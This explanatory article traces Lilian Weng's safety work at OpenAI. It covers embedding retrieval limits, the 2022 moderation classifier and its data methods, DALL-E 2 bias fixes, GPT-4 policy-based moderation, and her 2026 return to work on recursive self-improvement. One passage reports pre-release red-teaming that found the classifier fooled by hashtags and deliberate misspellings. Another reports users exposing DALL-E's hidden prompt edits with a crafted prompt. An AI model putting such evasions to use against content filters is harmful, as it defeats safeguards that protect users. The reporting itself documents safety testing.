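OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a newer embedding model since. In April 2026 it emailed developers to say it would retire text-embedding-3-small that year. This alarmed some who had built products around the model, as the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* shows, but OpenAI soon wrote again to say the announcement was a mistake. Even ada-002 was still on sale in 2026, at $0.10 per million tokens.

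Competitors have since moved ahead. Codesota's *MTEB*, an unofficial ranking, puts text-embedding-3-large sixth, 7.7 points behind the leader, which dates from 2024. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) reports a score of 71.7 for an open model with 677 million parameters, but on a newer version of the benchmark, so the score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Microsoft's new embedding model goes beyond text and can find answers in charts, tables and scanned pages, according to Modi (2026) in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*.

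### What a single embedding can't represent

All of OpenAI's models represent a text by one list of numbers, and no amount of training can remove the limits of that design. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, a study from Google DeepMind, proved a lower bound on how long the list must be. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that returns exactly that set. If the lowest-scoring right document must beat the highest-scoring wrong one by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d (the length of the list) must satisfy

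d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets. The proof treats each query as a point at distance 1 from the center of a d-dimensional space. Queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger one of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With a score gap of 0.2, a million documents and sets of 1,000, the bound is 3,296 dimensions, more than text-embedding-3-large has. The bound itself isn't a problem for the shop, because it is only 39 dimensions for 50,000 pages and sets of ten. More dimensions are needed in practice, however. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the lists directly to fit the test, without a language model, 100 documents in sets of two needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound was four.

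They then built a test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two right answers. Leading embedding models found less than 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. They did not test OpenAI's models. The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because the models also struggled with a version with only 46 documents, even though 12 dimensions are enough to represent it. Training on similar questions hardly helped.

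Keyword search, by contrast, works poorly when the question and the document use different words. When the researchers replaced words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents together with the questions, got every answer right. Reading 50,000 help pages for each question would be far too expensive, so the shop would do better to combine keyword search with embeddings and have a language model read the best few dozen results, although the model could then choose only among the pages the first search had found.

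## From content moderation to the Safety Systems team, 2021 to 2026

A company that sells access to a model doesn't control how people use it. Outside developers decide what to ask, and their users read answers that usually no one at the company has seen. Weng wrote about this problem in a blog post in March 2021, about three months after she began leading the Applied AI Research team.

The post surveys other people's research on toxic text. Weng wrote that language models learn from the internet and inevitably pick up some of its toxic behavior, so real products need strong controls over what a model generates. In one experiment she described, researchers had several models write 100 texts each without a prompt. For every model, the expected score of the most toxic text was above 0.5 on an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1. She thought better controls were hard to build because unsafe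 text comes in many kinds, which may need different treatment, and people disagree on how to define them. She also described a chatbot design in which a classifier checks both the user's message and the model's reply, and warned that too many false alarms would ruin the conversation.

In the December 2022 interview that OpenAI published, Weng named three of her team's safety projects among the work she was proudest of. The team had built test data and tasks to measure how readily a language model produces hateful, sexual or violent text. It had also written a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content and trained a classifier to detect such content and give the reason. The third project, still under way, was to make models less likely to produce it.

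The interviewer asked which urgent challenge AI could solve for society, and Weng answered with two problems in AI itself, alignment and safety. She thought both might depend on how well people can steer a model. If people had no efficient way to tell a system their goals, even an extremely powerful one would create less value than it could. A misaligned model is also a safety risk, because it hasn't learned what to avoid. She believed the field was on the right track towards artificial general intelligence, but that "scaling is not the only recipe".

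### Building the moderation classifier

The classifier is the best documented of the three projects. OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint on August 10, 2022, as a free service for API developers (OpenAI, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). It released a technical paper at the same time, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, in which Markov, Zhang and colleagues explain how they built the system. A conference published the paper in 2023.

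They began with five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They graded the first three by severity. For hate, the most severe grade covers threats and calls for violence, such as a call to kill the members of a group, and a lower one covers derogatory stereotypes, such as a claim that they are dishonest. Neutral statements about a group are acceptable, and so is hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. The grades gave the annotators fewer borderline cases to disagree about. The classifier estimates eight probabilities, one for each category and one each for the most severe grades of sexual content (anything involving minors), hate and violence.

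People then labeled texts by these rules. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, which produced inconsistent labels and hurt the model's training. The team held regular sessions to discuss disputed cases and rewrote the instructions with more examples.

Checking the labels was hard because unwanted content is rare. Suppose ten of the shop's 10,000 messages mention self-harm, and a classifier flags 20 messages, including eight of the ten. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that belong in the category, is 40%. Its recall, the share of the ten that it caught, is 80%. It makes 14 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.86%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a useless classifier that flags nothing.

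The same problem affects audits of human annotators, so for each category the auditors picked ten texts that annotators had labeled as undesired and ten that the model scored as more likely than not to be undesired. The second group helped reveal cases the annotators had missed. The auditors then computed a score that combines precision and recall.

To find remaining errors, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They audited some of the texts where the model's score didn't match the label, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabeled all the mismatched texts.

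### Finding rare examples

Only 0.04% of the user prompts the researchers sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one. Hateful threats were even rarer, at 0.017%. Public datasets were no substitute, because they mostly contain short texts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones.

Markov and colleagues turned to active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. They took a large random sample of customers' traffic, masked personal information and had the latest model score every text. They selected some texts at random, some because they scored high, and some because their score was close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Annotators labeled the selected texts, the researchers trained a new model, and the cycle began again. OpenAI obtained consent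 from the customers whose data it used and let them opt out.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round the model scored 500,000 texts, and annotators labeled about 2,000 of them. The researchers ran the same procedure with purely random selection for comparison.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
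| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. In a batch of 2,000, random selection would find about two examples of self-harm and active learning would find 37. The models trained on the active-learning data also improved more in every category. But if the model confidently scores a new kind of abuse as safe, annotators can see it only through the random part of the selection.

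### Synthetic data and the model

For self-harm and graphic violence, the researchers could find hardly any examples at first, so they had GPT-3 write some. One prompt template specified the type of self-harm, the narrator, the kind of text and the quality of the spelling, and the researchers varied these details to get different examples.

The researchers also used synthetic text to reduce bias. An early version of the classifier was highly confident that the phrase "black women." was hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. The model could then learn that neither an insult nor the mention of a group was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

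The effect shows up in the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each text a score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more of the bad texts but usually raises more false alarms. The area summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier gets 1, while random guessing gets roughly the category's share of all texts, which for self-harm would be below 0.001.

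A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hate and 0.063 for self-harm on customers' traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised these scores to 0.551 and 0.086. Another 60,000 labeled examples from real traffic raised them much further, to 0.843 and 0.621. Performance fell when the researchers added twice as much unchecked synthetic text from GPT-3 as they had labeled data.

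They also tried to get more out of the public data with domain adversarial training. A second network, the critic, tries to tell public texts from customers' texts by the numbers the classifier computes for them. The classifier learns to label texts correctly while leaving the critic as little difference as possible to find. In symbols, training minimizes

L_c + λ · max L_d

where L_c is the classification loss, L_d is the gap between the critic's average outputs for the two kinds of text, and λ, set to 0.01, controls how much the gap matters. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the model had labeled traffic, the gain shrank to 0.011, and the score for hate fell slightly. The technique is mainly useful to a company that has customers' texts but hasn't labeled them yet.

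The classifier is a small GPT model. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with eight small networks, or heads, each of which outputs the probability for one category. Separate heads kept the categories from interfering with each other. A text can score high in several categories.

Before each release, staff tried to make the model fail. They found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets, and that it had trouble telling hatred of Black people from hatred of black cats. It also handled deliberate misspellings poorly. The researchers partly fixed these problems by adding more synthetic examples.

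### Comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from the Google unit Jigsaw. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for nine of the 13 comparisons.

| Test | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set: hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's test set: violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw: identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
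| Jigsaw: insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw: obscene | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Jigsaw: threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw: toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| TweetEval: hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront: hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier won eight of the 13 tests, but each company did best on data labeled by its own definitions. Perspective won four of the five Jigsaw tests even though OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. Three of those four losses are hard to interpret because OpenAI has no category that exactly matches "obscene", "threat" or "toxic". The fairest tests are probably the tweets and the posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, since OpenAI trained on neither dataset. Its classifier was ahead on hate in both, by 0.05 and 0.03, which is a real but modest advantage. A customer whose definition of unwanted content was closer to Jigsaw's might well have preferred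 Perspective.

OpenAI published a test set drawn from public and model-generated text but did not release the one containing customer traffic, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests that matter most for the product.

Markov and colleagues acknowledged the classifier's limits. It could still give a text a higher hate score for containing the word "gay", and a higher sexual score for containing "her". A forum for gay users that blocked every flagged post could therefore lose more harmless posts than other forums would. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the model on those languages. They had designed the taxonomy around mostly American data, and its grade for illegal sexual activity roughly followed US law.

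The work also depended on people whose job was to read disturbing text. Markov and colleagues write that counselors vetted the annotators, who had access to mental health support and could opt out. Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* mentions a controversy over Kenyan workers who labeled offensive content for OpenAI, some of whom reported trauma, but it doesn't connect them to this classifier.

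### Social bias in DALL-E 2

Weng also worked on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 model for generating images from text. In the interview she said that DALL-E drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. She and the team designed a way to reduce such bias and a process for people to judge the results.

ForkLog reported that OpenAI announced a fix on July 18, 2022. This is probably the method Weng meant. It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix. OpenAI didn't give the rate before or after, so the result doesn't show how often users said this once the fix was in place. The earlier rate can't have been above about 8%, since 12 times any higher figure would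 exceed 100%.

OpenAI didn't explain how the fix worked, so users investigated. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". The software had evidently added the word to the end of the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist, in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), that the company changed "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

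Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which made it hard for the public to judge how biased the model was. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the fix "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased while society stayed the same. The Daily Beast argued that the bias came from the training data, which the fix did not change.

OpenAI had done some work on the data. Its filters for removing harmful images had unexpectedly created or amplified demographic bias, and it tried to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one. It called bias in the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying. Wachter and The Daily Beast were therefore right that the deeper problem remained, although changing the prompts could still help users who wanted varied pictures.

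Sasha Luccioni, Christopher Akiki and colleagues later found that DALL-E 2 generated white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to the summary *See how biased AI image models are*. Either the fix did little for such prompts or it wasn't active for the images the researchers studied. OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 in May 2026.

### Moderation with GPT-4

The 2022 classifier learned its rules from thousands of labels, so changing the rules could mean a lot of relabeling. In August 2023 Weng, Goel and Vallone proposed giving the rules to GPT-4 as text instead. Experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same ones using the written policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its choice and then clarify the policy until the labels match. A smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels can then handle most of the traffic more cheaply.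 The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that this puts a policy change into effect within hours, while retraining human moderators can take months.

OpenAI was already enforcing its own policies this way. Weng told Semafor that she hoped other companies would adopt the method, which could also work for social media and online shops. Large numbers of workers, often in developing countries, do much of that moderation, and it can be traumatic for them.

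In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4 did better than moderators with minimal training but worse than experienced ones, VentureBeat reported. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* questioned some of OpenAI's claims and said the company trusted its model a bit too much, though it accepted that AI has a place in moderation. Weng and colleagues warned that GPT-4 could have biases from its training and that people should keep checking its decisions. Their proposal was strongest as a way to find gaps in a policy and handle routine cases, leaving the difficult ones to experienced staff.

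OpenAI kept the moderation endpoint but replaced the models behind it. On April 28, 2025, it told developers it would retire its text-moderation models, and it shut them down on October 27. The replacement, omni-moderation, checks images as well as text. Of the three services Weng's team launched, moderation has had the smoothest transition, since customers only had to switch to a newer model.

### Safety Systems and the return to OpenAI

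After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI asked Weng to build a team to bring together its work on safeguards, according to her farewell post. By that August, Semafor was calling her the head of safety systems, so the Safety Systems team must have formed within about five months.

Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026) describes Weng's task as integrating OpenAI's safety team. This is more accurate than the claim by Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, that she built the team from scratch, because people at OpenAI had worked on safety for years. Some of the work carried over directly. For example, Todor Markov, the first author of the moderation paper, appears in the acknowledgments of the GPT-4 proposal. Safety Systems had more than 80 people when Weng left in November 2024, by then as vice president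 of research and safety. Huxiu notes that she didn't publicly criticize the company.

In February 2025 Weng co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and four others. She left in July 2026, saying she wanted a more "predictable" and "scoped" role, The Next Web reported. OpenAI confirmed on July 29 that she was coming back.

Her new field is recursive self-improvement, which Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes as AI systems playing a growing role in improving future generations of AI. Huxiu reports that her research interests had already moved towards reasoning and self-improvement while she was at Thinking Machines. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving systems will find better alignment methods, but many safety experts fear that alignment won't keep up with the systems' other abilities.

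According to Huxiu, OpenAI told TechCrunch and Business Insider that Weng would lead a senior team supporting work across its research groups, including work on recursive self-improvement. CFi.CN's *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026) reports that the team's purpose is to speed up OpenAI's internal research, especially on recursive self-improvement. Neither account of OpenAI's statement lists safety among her responsibilities.
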